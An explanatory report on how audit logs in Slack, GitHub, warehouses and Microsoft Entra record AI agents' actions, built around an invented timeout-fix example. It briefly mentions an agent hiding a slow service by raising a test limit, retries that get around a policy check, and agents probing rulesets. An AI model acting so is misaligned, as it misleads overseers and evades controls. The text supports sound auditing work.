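# Audit trails for AI agents in Slack, GitHub and enterprise systems

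## What an audit trail for an AI agent has to show

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what happened in a computer system, which an organisation keeps so that someone can work out later who did what. Companies now want audit trails for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling tools in several steps, with little or no human direction between them. Many companies give agents accounts in the software their employees use, such as Slack for messaging, GitHub for storing and reviewing code, databases, ticket trackers and email. An agent's actions there usually leave some record, but the records sit in different systems under different account names, and many of them follow a design from when each account belonged to a person.

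### One request and the records it leaves

The following example is invented, but products of this kind exist. They include Claude Tag, which was in public beta as of October 2026 according to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, and the workspace agents in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

At 10:02 on a Tuesday, an engineer named Dana tags the agent in her team's Slack channel and asks why the checkout service keeps failing its deployment test, an automatic check that new code must pass before it reaches customers. At 10:06 her colleague Tomas tells the agent in the same thread to fix the problem if it's only the timeout, and to keep the ticket up to date. The agent queries the company's data warehouse, a central database of business and operational records, and finds that the checkout service now takes eight seconds to respond, while the test times out after five. The agent raises the limit to ten seconds,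 opens a pull request on GitHub (a proposal to merge changed code into the main version) and posts the link in the thread. A full test run takes most of the day. At 16:40, after Dana has gone home, the tests pass and the agent moves the ticket to "ready for review".

Dana asked a question, and only Tomas asked for a change. The agent chose to run the warehouse query without being asked.

Dana, Tomas and their employer are all principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf and authority the agent acts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) also applies the word to agents and even tools, but still treats the human at the top as the source of legitimate authority. It puts the company that deploys the agent one layer below the human and notes that the two layers can conflict. A user may ask for something that company policy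 forbids, or the company may expose a tool that the user has no right to use. Tomas, for example, may not have a warehouse account.

Every request the agent makes to outside software, such as running the query or opening the pull request, is a tool call. The whole run from 10:02 to 16:40 is one session, with its own identifier on the agent's platform. For each tool call the agent presents an access token, a credential that shows the service what the program may do and for whom. The warehouse and GitHub accept the agent's tokens because an administrator created a service account in each, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. The agent has a shared connection to both, meaning it uses the same stored credential no matter who in the channel gives it a task. In the ticket tracker, Dana clicked through an authorisation screen last month, so the agent has delegated access instead.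 It acts with her permissions, and in this tracker the 16:40 change appears under her name.

Slack, GitHub, the warehouse and the tracker each keep an audit log, a time-stamped list of events that each name an actor, an action and its object. The agent's platform keeps a session transcript, which contains the prompts, responses, tool calls and tool results. The agent program may also send telemetry, a stream of events, to a collector the administrator has chosen. Large companies gather their logs in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, where security staff can search the records of many services together. If somebody asks on Wednesday why the test's time limit has doubled, a reviewer would probably start by searching the SIEM.

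### Five questions about any action

The reviewer has five things to find out. For the pull request, the answers and the records that could supply them look like this.

| Question | Answer in the example | Record that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| What was the action? | A higher time limit, in a proposal to merge | GitHub's log and code history; the transcript for the exact content of the call |
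| Which agent and session performed it? | The channel's agent, in the session that began at 10:02 | The service account's name in GitHub for the agent; the transcript for the session |
| Who asked for it? | Tomas, in a thread that Dana started | The Slack thread; the transcript |
| Under what authority? | The service account's permission to change this code | Permission and token records in GitHub and the company's identity system; the agent's configuration |
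| Why did the agent choose it? | The warehouse figures pointed to a timeout, and Tomas had said to fix one | The transcript, so far as the model's written reasoning reflects what drove the choice |

No single log row answers all five questions, and the third and fourth are easy to confuse. Tomas asked for the change, but the authority to make it came from the administrator's grant to the service account, not from his own GitHub permissions.

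*SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for agents, sets out a stricter record. Each tool call should carry the chain P = [p0, p1, …, pk], where p0 is the principal who started the task and each later p is an agent one level further down, because an agent may start a sub-agent to do part of its task. The record should also include the agent that planned the action, the agent that executed it, the tool, the authority in force, and the rules the system checked, with the outcome of each check. The authority in force covers only what every member of the chain may do. Suppose the service account can write to every code repository in the company and Tomas only to the checkout team's. Under this rule, his request covers only a change to checkout. A reviewer who has only the service account's name cannot tell that the request was limited in this way.

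The fifth question, why the agent acted, is newer. When an employee changes a setting, the log can leave out the reason because somebody can ask the employee later. An agent can also be asked later, but it will generate a new answer that may not match what drove the original choice. So *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agent software, requires an audit trail to include why the agent decided to act and to link each action to the request that triggered it. However, the sample code printed with the pattern records the time, session, function name and phase of the call, but has no entry for the reason.

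*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers rules that a machine can check against a log, such as "this tool requires prior approval from a user". The result can be "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". The paper includes a proposition that if every relevant step lacks a field the rule depends on, the result is "undecidable" however many events the log contains. Suppose a company lets an agent change code only when a member of the owning team has asked. GitHub records the change, the time and the service account. If it does not record that Tomas asked for the change, the reviewer cannot tell from GitHub alone whether the agent kept to the rule, and has to go to another system.

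Nian and colleagues also distinguish between whether an action appears in the log and whether its entry has the fields needed to reconstruct it. A count of log entries would miss this difference. Their example is a database call logged without the query's arguments or the data returned. A similar entry for the warehouse query would confirm that the agent looked something up at about 10:10, but it would not help anyone judge whether the figures supported the diagnosis.

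### When one account is not one person

Slack's *Using the Audit Logs API* states that "an actor will always be a user on a workspace." In its sample entry for a channel that an app created, the actor's type is "user", and the app's name, Channel Spinner, appears where a person's name would. Another block identifies the app, its permissions and its creator, so a reviewer can tell that a program created the channel. The entry has no field for a person who asked the program to create it. The log also omits the content of messages, so Tomas's instruction at 10:06 is in the Slack thread but not in Slack's audit log.

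Investigators make the same assumption when they use these logs. Slack's engineering blog gives the example of Matt, a salesperson who is about to leave a fictional company. The log flags signs of automated scraping, an unfamiliar client program and an unusual number of downloads. The investigator filters for the files, finds what looks like a list of sales leads, and can sign Matt out of all his sessions from the same screen. This procedure is sensible, but the only other explanation it allows for is that an outsider stole Matt's login, which the investigator can check using network addresses and logs from Matt's computer. An agent adds a third possibility, that a program with permission did something nobody quite wanted. Signs of automation are also a much weaker warning on an agent's account, because they are expected there.

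The agent in the example acts through Dana's account, so the ticket history shows her changing the status at 16:40, when she was on her way home. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, reports that services often log an agent's call on a user's behalf exactly as if the user had made it. Some of the tasks it describes, such as setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits, run for days or weeks, and by then the time of an action is little help in working out who was behind it.

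The agent also serves several people in one conversation. OAuth, the standard most programs use to get limited access to someone's account, is designed for one user who grants one program some of their own permissions. South found no widely used protocol for an agent that a group shares. In the paper's example, a finance chief's agent answers questions in a channel. The agent can read salaries because the finance chief can, and it may post them where everyone else in the channel sees them. The payroll system's log would presumably show an ordinary, permitted read. Products have changed since the paper came out in October 2025, but the difficulty comes from OAuth's one-user design, not from any particular product.

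An audit trail also has to show what people intended. South observes that a click on a button is a clear grant of intent that an auditor can check afterwards, whereas an agent has to interpret what people write. Tomas wrote "keep the ticket up to date" and may have wanted the agent to add a comment. The agent changed the ticket's status, which in many teams prompts other people to start work. A log that records the new status under Dana's name is accurate about the event but misleading about both people, because Dana didn't make the change and Tomas didn't quite ask for it.

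### Stopping, diagnosing, assigning responsibility

How good a record has to be depends on what the company wants it for, and people who ask for "an audit trail" often have different purposes in mind.

Someone may want to stop an action while it is still under way. If the agent's query starts to copy the whole customer table, an entry that reaches the SIEM twenty minutes later is too late to help. The surest method is to have software check each tool call before it runs and write the record at the same moment. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a check of this kind with tamper-evident records, so speed does not seem to be the obstacle, at least in their set-up. It is harder to decide what to block, and to block it without stopping other work. Signing Matt out affects only Matt, but switching off the agent's GitHub account would halt Tomas's fix and every other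 task the agent is doing through that account.

Finding a fault afterwards can wait a day, but it requires a detailed log. An engineer who suspects that the agent hid a slow service by extending a time limit, instead of reporting the slowness, needs the query, the figures it returned and any failed attempts. Whether Dana or Tomas made the request hardly matters to that engineer. A thin log tends to omit the failed steps. Nian and colleagues give the case of an agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The log records both actions but omits the first draft that a policy check blocked, the rewrite, and the human approval of the second version, so an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy.

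An audit trail has to show who was responsible for an action, with evidence that holds up in a dispute. Tomas may say that he meant a comment, Dana that she was on a train, and the vendor that its agent followed instructions. To sort this out, the reviewer needs the whole chain from the person to the final call. A log of only the last agent's call identifies the executor but not whoever delegated the task. A summary such as "the agent decided to raise the limit" is also inadequate because, as *SARC* notes, it erases the difference between a decision that somebody delegated and one that the agent made alone. Since the company or the vendor may be a party to the dispute, the reviewer also needs some assurance that neither has edited the record.

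### Who has to make this possible

Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditing and auditability, which people tend to use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, a state in which an auditor can decide whether a system complied with policy and who answers for a violation. Auditing is the work of using evidence to reach that goal. Auditability is the system's capacity to support this work by producing and preserving enough trustworthy evidence.

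The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks. Under the principle of auditability, authorized people must be able to reconstruct and check an agent's decisions as well as its actions, "throughout and after execution". To cover decisions, an audit trail has to show why the agent acted, which a list of tool calls doesn't do. The trail also has to be available while the agent is running, so a transcript produced only at the end of a session is not enough.

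The companion report then divides responsibility for the audit trail. Agent developers build the logging, which should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of reasoning. Those traces should show how the agent broke the goal into parts, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information affected its choices. Developers also provide an interface where users can inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers, such as Dana's employer, adapt the logging to their own setting, protect the logs, make tampering evident, and set up monitoring and alerts to support incident response. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordination layer has to keep the trail coherent from one agent to the next.

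Under this division of responsibility, the agent's vendor must give Dana's company a transcript detailed enough to reconstruct the warehouse query and the reasoning that followed it, and the company must store a copy safely. The services where the agent acts have no such duty. GitHub and the maker of the ticket tracker decide whether their logs have a field for Tomas, and neither the vendor nor Dana's company can add one.

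The contributors call their findings exploratory, and official guidance is also at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public about two of these matters. They asked how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how to bind an agent's action to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. The comment period closed on 2 April 2026.

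## The account an agent acts under

An agent needs an account to query a data warehouse or open a pull request, and whoever sets up the agent has to choose one. The choice determines whose name appears in the warehouse's or GitHub's log and whose permissions limit the agent. The name and the permissions usually belong to the same person or program, but Claude Tag has a case where they belong to different ones.

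### Three arrangements

The agent can act through a user's own account. Dana connects her GitHub and warehouse accounts to the agent, and it works with exactly her permissions, as it already does in the ticket tracker. Each service logs the agent's actions under Dana's name. Anthropic's earlier Slack product, Claude Code in Slack, runs each session under an individual user's account, according to the company's *Claude Tag* page.

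The agent can also have its own service account. The log then shows that account's name, and the agent has whatever permissions the administrator gave the account. Dana's and Tomas's own permissions don't affect it, so the agent may be able to read a table that Tomas can't open, and may be unable to read one that Dana opens every day.

An agent can also use a shared connection built on someone's personal account. Suppose Lena, who set up the agent, signed in to the data warehouse with her own login and let the agent use that credential for everyone in the channel. The warehouse then logs all of the agent's queries under Lena's name, even when she is on holiday, and her permissions determine what the agent can access.

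The connection built on Lena's account is the worst of these for an audit trail, because its log entries look complete. With a service account, the reviewer can at least see from the name that a program acted and that they still have to find out who asked it to. An entry under Lena's name could mean that she ran the query herself, or that the agent ran it for her or for Tomas. Unless the warehouse also records which program used the login, the reviewer can't interpret the entry without knowing how the agent was configured.

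### How Claude Tag handles a request in a channel

Anthropic launched Claude Tag on 23 June 2026 for its Team and Enterprise plans, and the product was still in public beta in early December. In a Slack channel it uses accounts of its own. Claude, the agent, posts as the Claude app in Slack, opens pull requests as the Claude GitHub App, and has a service account in each other tool the company connects. If the agent in Dana's channel were Claude Tag, Anthropic's documentation implies this sequence for the warehouse query:

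1. Dana tags Claude in the channel, and her message opens a session in a thread beneath it. (A scheduled task can open a session too.)
2. Anthropic's infrastructure starts a sandbox for the thread, which is an isolated environment where Claude reads files and runs code. The sandbox holds none of the company's stored credentials.
3. Claude sends a request for the warehouse. The request has to cross Agent Proxy, the network boundary around the sandbox, which checks the destination against the administrator's rules. If no rule allows the destination, the proxy blocks the request and Claude names the blocked host in the thread.
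4. If a rule does allow it, Agent Proxy takes the matching credential from a separate store and attaches it to the request. Neither the model nor the sandbox receives the key.
5. The warehouse runs the query for the service account, and Claude posts the result in the thread under the Claude app's name.

When Tomas joins the thread at 10:06, his instruction goes to the same session. His name has no effect on the fourth step, where Agent Proxy picks a credential based on the destination and what the administrator has applied to the channel, the workspace or the whole organisation. Anthropic presents this as an advantage, since what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked". It also means that the requester's identity doesn't reach the warehouse.

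GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy that limits Claude to the repositories an administrator has granted to the channel, though Claude may still be able to copy public repositories outside that list. *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack and how to configure it* (2026), from the security company Tenable, identifies the GitHub credential as an installation token, which belongs to the Claude GitHub App and not to any employee. Tenable's researchers examined the product soon after launch.

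For other services, the result depends on what the administrator connects. Tenable found that connectors using OAuth, such as Google Drive, reuse the credential of the administrator who connected them. If the administrator signs in with a personal login, the shared connection runs on a personal account, which the product was designed to avoid. Anthropic tells administrators to sign in with an account made for Claude instead, because anyone in a channel where the connector applies can use the connected account through Claude. It also advises against reusing another bot's key, so that the agent's activity stays separate in each tool's log.

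Even a dedicated account may not show which channel a query came from. Claude Tag keeps a distinct identity for each private channel, with its own access and memory, but the warehouse receives only the credential. The first credential an administrator adds for a service from the main connectors page immediately applies in every workspace and channel. Unless the administrator later adds credentials for particular channels, queries from Dana's team and the finance team would presumably appear in the warehouse's log under the same service account.

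In a newer option, Claude can prove its identity with a signed token that lasts ten minutes, which removes the need for a stored key. The company's cloud provider or gateway has to support this. Anthropic puts the organisation and the agent in the token, and each agent belongs to one Slack channel. For a request from Slack, the token can also include the channel's ID. It doesn't identify the person who made the request, so a gateway that reads the token could trace the query to Dana's channel, but not to Dana or Tomas.

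### Direct messages and personal connectors

If Dana instead sends Claude a one-to-one direct message and has connected her own Claude account, the session runs on that account. Claude uses her connected tools and her credentials for them, so the warehouse or tracker logs its actions under her name.

Pull requests are the exception, because Claude opens them as the Claude GitHub App even when Dana asks in a direct message, although it can then work only with repositories connected on Dana's own account. The repository's history shows the same author whether the work was requested in the team's channel or in Dana's direct messages, even though different limits applied. If it was requested in a direct message, the conversation behind the change isn't in any channel.

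In a group direct message that includes Claude, the agent uses its own service accounts, as it does in a channel. So the warehouse's log can show different names for two conversations that look almost alike in Slack's sidebar.

Anthropic has since mixed the two models. According to its documentation from around July 2026, tools that an employee had connected to a personal Claude account worked only in direct messages. By early December, Claude could also use these "personal connectors" in a channel. In Anthropic's example, someone asks in a channel for a free half-hour in their calendar, and a prompt that only they can see asks whether Claude may use the calendar connector. They can allow it, allow it but review every result before it appears in the thread, or refuse. They can also save their answer for future requests so that the prompt stops appearing. Claude does the work with that person's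 permissions and records it under their name.

Several rules stop people from using each other's connectors. Claude may use Dana's connectors only for a request Dana made. If Tomas makes a request in the same thread, Claude handles it with the channel's access. While working on Dana's task, Claude should treat Tomas's messages as information, not instructions. Claude never uses anyone's personal connectors for work it starts on a schedule.

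Under these rules, the odd entry in the running example, where the agent changed the ticket with Dana's permissions because Tomas had told it to, shouldn't occur. Claude Tag would use the channel's own tracker account for Tomas's instruction, and if the channel had none, it would leave the ticket unchanged. This isn't guaranteed, because one of the rules depends on Claude telling instructions from background information. The connector rule is stricter. Anthropic says Claude can't use Dana's connectors at all in response to someone else's message.

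The drawback for the reviewer is that one Slack thread can now leave entries under two kinds of name. For example, a query through the channel's connector appears under a service account, while a calendar search in the same thread through Dana's connector appears under Dana. Also, only Dana can open the detailed session for the calendar search.

### ChatGPT workspace agents and the builder's account

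OpenAI's workspace agents let an employee build an agent and share it with colleagues, who run it from ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes two types of authentication, and the builder picks one for each connected app. With an "end-user account", each person who runs the agent signs in to the app as themselves. With an "agent-owned account", the agent uses a shared connection and nobody has to sign in during the run.

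A connection with the second label, "agent-owned", can use a service account, as the label suggests, or the builder's personal account. OpenAI recommends a service account where possible. If Lena signs in with her own account instead, the connection is still labeled "agent-owned", so a reviewer who finds that label in the agent's configuration has to check whose login the builder used.

In Slack, every app the agent uses must have a shared connection, so a builder who started with end-user accounts has to switch them before the agent will work. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), dated 29 April, explains that Slack cannot pause a run to let each person who calls on the agent sign in. If Dana runs an agent with end-user accounts in ChatGPT, the warehouse logs her name. Once the builder has prepared the same agent for Slack, the warehouse logs a query Dana requests there under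 a service account or Lena's name.

Claude Tag's personal connectors suggest that Slack doesn't necessarily prevent an agent from using an employee's own accounts. The employee has already connected the calendar to a Claude account, so Claude can ask for permission in the thread and continue once the employee approves, without a full sign-in. OpenAI could presumably do something similar, but it would still need a rule for scheduled runs and for threads where several people give instructions.

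OpenAI warns builders that if they use their own account for a shared connection, other people may be able to trigger actions through it from Slack. It also tells administrators that anyone who can use such an agent may be able to read data or perform actions "as the creator". This is the problem South described with the finance chief's agent. If Tomas got salaries out of Lena's agent this way, the warehouse's log would show only a permitted read by Lena.

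OpenAI suggests keeping such an agent in a trusted channel that only employees can join, and limiting what the app connection can do. Builders can add constraints, such as allowing the agent to email only addresses at one company. These constraints apply to the agent's requests, not to the data an app returns. A rule that stops the agent from searching mail for the word "confidential" won't stop another search from returning a message that contains it. Agents also ask for approval before they write to an app, unless the builder changes that default, but answering Tomas's question about salaries only requires reading data, so this default wouldn't apply.

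### Agents in Microsoft's company directory

Microsoft gives agents identities in the company directory instead of in each separate tool. Companies use its directory service, Microsoft Entra, to keep employees' accounts and decide what each can open. Microsoft's documentation says Entra's Agent ID framework adds several new kinds of entry for agents, which a company creates in a fixed order.

Entra starts with a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. When an administrator approves the blueprint, Entra adds a matching object, the blueprint principal, to the company's directory. The company or its agent platform then uses the blueprint to create an agent identity for each agent that needs its own. Dana's employer might have one blueprint for an agent that repairs failing tests, with one identity for the checkout team's agent and another for the payments team's. A reviewer could see from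 each identity's link to the blueprint that both are the same kind of agent.

An agent identity is close to a service account. Microsoft Entra's audit log records its actions under a service principal, Microsoft's term for a program's identity in the directory. An agent identity can't sign in through Entra's ordinary sign-in pages, so the company can add an agent's user account, which appears in the directory much like an employee's account. The log records that account's actions as a user's.

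A "user" in the log may be a program with its own account. By default, Microsoft's audit logs don't separate agents from other identities, so a reviewer has to take the object's ID from the log entry and look it up in the directory to tell which it is. A reviewer who sees an ordinary-looking user may not think to check.

If an administrator deletes a blueprint or an agent identity, the agent's user account stays in the directory. The account can no longer authenticate, but Entra doesn't show it as disabled or deleted, and somebody has to remove it by hand. Until then, the leftover account makes it harder to tell which agents a company still runs.

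Setup time and directory limits restrict how many agents can have accounts like this. According to a design note from Microsoft, setting up Teams and Exchange, the company's chat and mail services, takes 10 to 15 minutes per identity. Each agent user also counts towards a default directory limit of 300,000 entries. The note recommends such accounts for agents that run for days and need a lasting identity, but not for an agent that helps somebody for five minutes. A company with 100,000 employees who each start several sessions a day would reach the directory limit if each session had its own account. The note's alternative is to run the agent as the human, which makes the names in the audit trail ambiguous. Short tasks are probably the most common, so a company that accepts the arguments for separate accounts may still have most of its agents acting under employees' names.

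### The case for separate accounts, and the objection

In the June 2026 Anthropic post *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, Noah Zweben of the Claude Code team argues that it stops making sense for an agent to act as the user in a shared channel. Agents now schedule their own work and respond to events long after the person who made the request has logged off. When three engineers and a product manager are all directing one agent, no single person's permissions would be right every time.

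Zweben adds some practical benefits. If the agent uses no employee's credentials, people in a shared channel can't reach someone's private documents through it. An administrator can stop the agent by revoking one identity, without searching dozens of personal accounts for things it did. Its actions also appear in each connected service's log under its own name.

The argument from logs seems right for any vendor's agent, as the ticket change under Dana's name showed. The argument about private documents has weakened since June. It holds only if administrators follow the advice to connect dedicated accounts, and Anthropic itself now allows personal credentials in channels, with prompts and reviews to limit the risk.

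The objection is that people can get things through the agent that they can't get through their own accounts. Zweben concedes this in the same post. If the channel's profile gives Claude access to a repository, a channel member without access can ask Claude to read it. In the running example, Tomas can ask for checkout figures and get them even if he has no warehouse account.

Tenable's researchers reported Claude Tag's access model to Anthropic on 30 June, a week after launch. Anthropic replied the same day, explaining how the access model works, and later passed Tenable's comments on the setup process to its product team. According to Tenable, nothing links the Slack user who makes a request to that user's permissions in the connected service. By contrast, Slack's own GitHub integration uses each person's own GitHub token. Tenable also notes that deployment bots and automated workflows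 have long used the same pattern as Claude Tag.

Like an agent, a deployment bot lets people do something their own accounts can't, but it does one fixed thing that somebody reviewed in advance. An agent with a warehouse account will take almost any question that the account's access lets it answer, and no administrator can review those questions ahead of time.

A post published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, calls the problem "authorization laundering". It says that people join channels for convenience or to keep up with a project, and that nobody designed channel membership as a list of who may read the warehouse. Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* agrees that the agent needs its own identity but objects that Anthropic's approach encourages broad, lasting permissions. Curity sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its complaint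 matches what Anthropic recommends. Zweben writes that teams who get the most out of Claude grant generous access at the start and reduce it later.

This is mainly a dispute about access, but it also affects the audit trail. When Tomas gets his figures, the warehouse logs a permitted query from a permitted account, so nobody can tell from the log that he bypassed his own access limits. *SARC* limits an action's authority to what everyone in the chain is allowed to do. That rule would have stopped the query, but the check needs Tomas's identity, which the warehouse never receives.

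### Three replies

Anthropic's simplest reply is that administrators can limit the agent in each channel to what the channel's least-privileged member can access. If everyone in Dana's channel may already read the checkout tables, and the agent can read only those, nobody gains extra access by asking it. This works as long as the membership stays the same. Once a contractor joins, either the administrator narrows the agent's access for the whole team or the contractor gets more access than their own account allows. A public channel may have no stable membership, since anyone can join one in most Slack workspaces. In a warning quoted by Tenable, Anthropic tells administrators to keep powerful credentials in private channels for this reason.

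A Claude Tag connector has no setting for which folders or projects the agent may open, so the administrator has to restrict the account inside Google Drive or the ticket tracker. By default, a service's first credential goes to every channel, but Claude doesn't respond in a channel that includes a Slack guest unless somebody changes the setting.

By default, anyone in a channel where Claude is present can give it a task. On the Enterprise plan, an organisation's owner can use role controls to restrict this to people with a Claude account and a role that includes Claude Tag. If the owner had done so and Tomas lacked such a role, Claude could read his 10:06 message as context but wouldn't act on it, and the fix would have to wait for Dana.

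The restriction is easy to misconfigure. Every built-in role grants access automatically, so an owner who turns the restriction on but leaves everybody on the standard "User" role excludes only people without a suitable Claude account. If someone belongs to several groups, one role that grants access is enough, even if the others don't grant it. A role also controls only whether Tomas may use Claude at all. If he may, he gets everything the channel's profile allows, including the warehouse.

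Checking the requester's own permissions would address the objection directly. In the June post, Zweben announced plans for such a check, under which Claude would act only if both the channel's profile and the requesting user's permissions allowed it. He also announced one-off grants that would let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access.

The user-level check does not appear to have shipped. In early December 2026, Anthropic's documentation still stated that Claude can read and summarise a document for a requester who can't open it, if a connector in the channel can. Anthropic's *Release notes*, which run to 12 November, don't announce the check, though the 5 November entry mentions "additional access controls" for Enterprise customers without describing them. Personal connectors let Dana bring her own permissions into a channel but don't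 stop Tomas from using the channel's.

Even once the check is available, someone will have to decide whose permissions it should use. In the running example, checking Dana's permissions might allow the warehouse query, while checking Tomas's might block it. No one is making a request when a scheduled job runs at three in the morning, which Anthropic gave as a reason for separate accounts.

### The running example under each arrangement

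The table lists the names that should appear for the agent's reply in Slack, the pull request on GitHub and the warehouse query. Tomas's name is in none of the cells, though Slack keeps the message in which he asked for the change. Running the agent on his account instead of Dana's would have put his name in GitHub's log, but if he has no warehouse account, the agent couldn't have diagnosed the fault.

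| Arrangement | Slack | GitHub | Warehouse | Whose access sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's own account, in a product that uses it everywhere | Dana | Dana | Dana | Dana's |
| Dana's own account, through a direct message to Claude Tag | No reply in the team's channel | Claude GitHub App | Dana | Dana's |
| The agent's own accounts, as with Claude Tag in a channel | Claude app | Claude GitHub App | The agent's service account | What the administrator granted |
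| Shared connections built on Lena's account, as a ChatGPT workspace agent in Slack may have | The agent's Slack app | Lena | Lena | Lena's, within any constraints on the agent |

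## What Slack, GitHub and identity systems record

Several vendors' logs now have fields, besides the account name, that mark an action as an agent's work. These fields are most informative for agents the vendor runs itself. The agent in Dana's channel comes from a different company, so its entries tend to look like those of an ordinary program or an employee.

The sample entries below use the vendors' field names with invented values and omit irrelevant fields. Most are in JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with its value.

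### GitHub's own agent

GitHub runs a coding agent called Copilot cloud agent, which works on a task in the background and then opens a pull request. Suppose Tomas had described the timeout in an issue, GitHub's form for reporting a fault or a task, and assigned the issue to Copilot. The company's audit log would then contain an entry like this:

```
{
  "action": "pull_request.create",
  "actor": "Copilot",
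  "actor_is_agent": true,
  "agent_session_id": "7c1e40b2-93d5-4f0a-8e11-5a6b20c4d9f7",
  "user": "tomas-k",
  "repo": "shop/checkout"
}
```

GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* defines the most important fields. `action` records what the agent did, `actor_is_agent` is true for every agent event, and `user` identifies the person who initiated the event. `agent_session_id` appears only when the event came from an agent session. A reviewer can search for this ID to find the agent's other actions on GitHub in that session.

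This is a good record because it names Tomas and the agent, Copilot, separately. If it named only one of them, the reviewer would have to work out the other.

An enterprise owner can search the audit log for `actor:Copilot` to see only Copilot's activity. A company can also give people an AI administrator role that includes permission to view audit logs. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (26 February 2026) lists this role among the features of an earlier preview, along with an event called `agent_session.task` that records when a session started, finished or failed. An engineer with neither role, such as Dana, would have to ask someone else to look.

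GitHub's log gives less detail about what an agent changed. According to GitHub's guidance for enterprises, the log covers session creation, commits, pull requests and policy changes, but not the steps the agent took. To find out which files an agent touched, a company has to match log entries with webhook payloads, the messages GitHub sends to another system when something happens in a repository. For a single pull request, a reviewer can open it and see the change, for example from five seconds to ten.

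The flag is more useful for searching across many events. GitHub suggests alerts for entries where `actor_is_agent` is true and the action touches a ruleset, since these could show an agent trying to get around a control. It also suggests counting agent sessions per user per day, because a sudden rise might mean someone has stolen an account.

A session is harder to interpret when two people give instructions. Tomas could assign the issue, and Dana could later mention Copilot in a pull request comment and ask for a longer limit. GitHub's definition of `user` suggests that Dana's name would go on the work that followed her comment. But the documentation doesn't cover this case, so a reviewer would be wise to read the comments too.

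### The link in the commit

The code itself has a second record. A commit is a saved set of changes with a message attached, and GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* describes what Copilot puts there. Copilot is the author, the person who gave it the task is the co-author, and since March 2026 the message has included a line called `Agent-Logs-Url`:

```
Raise checkout test timeout to 10 seconds

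Co-authored-by: Tomas K
Agent-Logs-Url: [link to the session log]
```

Anyone who can read the repository can see these lines, even without access to the audit log. An engineer who wonders a year later why the limit is ten seconds can use the commit to find Tomas and the session.

Co-author lines are only text. Daniel Vaughan (2026), who writes about coding agents, notes that people can easily strip them and that agents apply them inconsistently. A developer who combines several commits into one before merging could accidentally lose the link to the agent.

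Vaughan also describes AgenTag, Ghaleb's method for identifying which agent wrote a pull request from the request itself. On 33,580 pull requests from five agents, it reached a weighted F1 score of 0.96, where 1 would mean no missed or false identifications. The text of the pull request was more revealing than the code. The weighted score makes the method look more general than it is, because it depends mostly on OpenAI's Codex, which wrote 64.9% of the pull requests, while Claude Code wrote only 1.4%. A method like this could help an investigator who has no other lead, but it only estimates which agent wrote the pull request and can't identify the person who asked for it.

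### Other companies' agents on GitHub

On 4 February, GitHub (2026) announced a public preview of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex inside GitHub. When a company enables them, GitHub installs an app for each, named "anthropic code agent" and "openai code agent". The apps' actions appear in the audit log, but GitHub leaves both apps out of the account's list of installed apps, so a reviewer who sees an unfamiliar name in the log can't look it up there.

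GitHub very probably marks Claude and Codex as agents, though its documentation doesn't say so outright. Its 26 February post on AI controls describes an agents page that filters the audit log to show "Copilot and third-party agents", which would be difficult without a marker. The enterprise guidance also names Claude and Codex among the agents it covers, and recommends `actor_is_agent` and `agent_session_id` for tracing what agents do. The narrower `actor:Copilot` search could still miss them if their entries list the app's name as the actor, so the agents page is a better starting point for a reviewer.

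GitHub also has agent apps, another category in public preview. A partner builds the agent, GitHub runs it on Copilot cloud agent, and each user authorises it through OAuth to act on their behalf. An audit log entry could plausibly name Copilot, the partner's app or the user as the actor, and the documentation doesn't specify which.

According to GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity* (7 August 2026), daily and 28-day usage reports now list each recognised agent app with a stable `agent_id` and a count of user-started interactions. Some reports break this down by user, so they could confirm that Tomas used a particular agent on Tuesday, but they don't connect that use to a pull request.

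Claude Tag sessions begin in Slack, unlike the Claude sessions that people start inside GitHub. Claude Tag uses the Claude GitHub App, and GitHub doesn't guarantee in its documentation that `actor_is_agent` will be true for that app. GitHub also has no session of its own to record in `agent_session_id`, and it never receives the name of the person who made the request in Slack. Two pull requests that Claude wrote for the same person may therefore leave quite different entries, depending on whether the person asked in GitHub or in Slack.

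### An agent with a developer's token

Many coding agents run on a developer's own computer and use that developer's credentials. If Dana gave such an agent her personal access token, a credential she can create in her GitHub settings, the entry might look like this:

```
{
  "action": "pull_request.create",
  "actor": "dana-r",
  "programmatic_access_type": "Personal access token (classic)",
  "hashed_token": "kX3fQ0v7...",
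  "token_scopes": "repo",
  "user_agent": "coding-tool/2.4"
}
```

GitHub does not appear to mark an entry like this as an agent's, and it's hard to see how it could, because the request is much the same as one from any of Dana's scripts. The `user_agent` field may contain the name of the program that sent the request, but the program sets that name itself.

The other fields identify the credential. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains that `hashed_token` is a SHA-256 hash, a fixed string computed from the token that doesn't reveal it. The log records the type of access and the token's scopes (its permissions) alongside the hash. GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023) extended this to events where someone pushes or fetches code, including those where the program uses an SSH key or a deploy key instead of a token.

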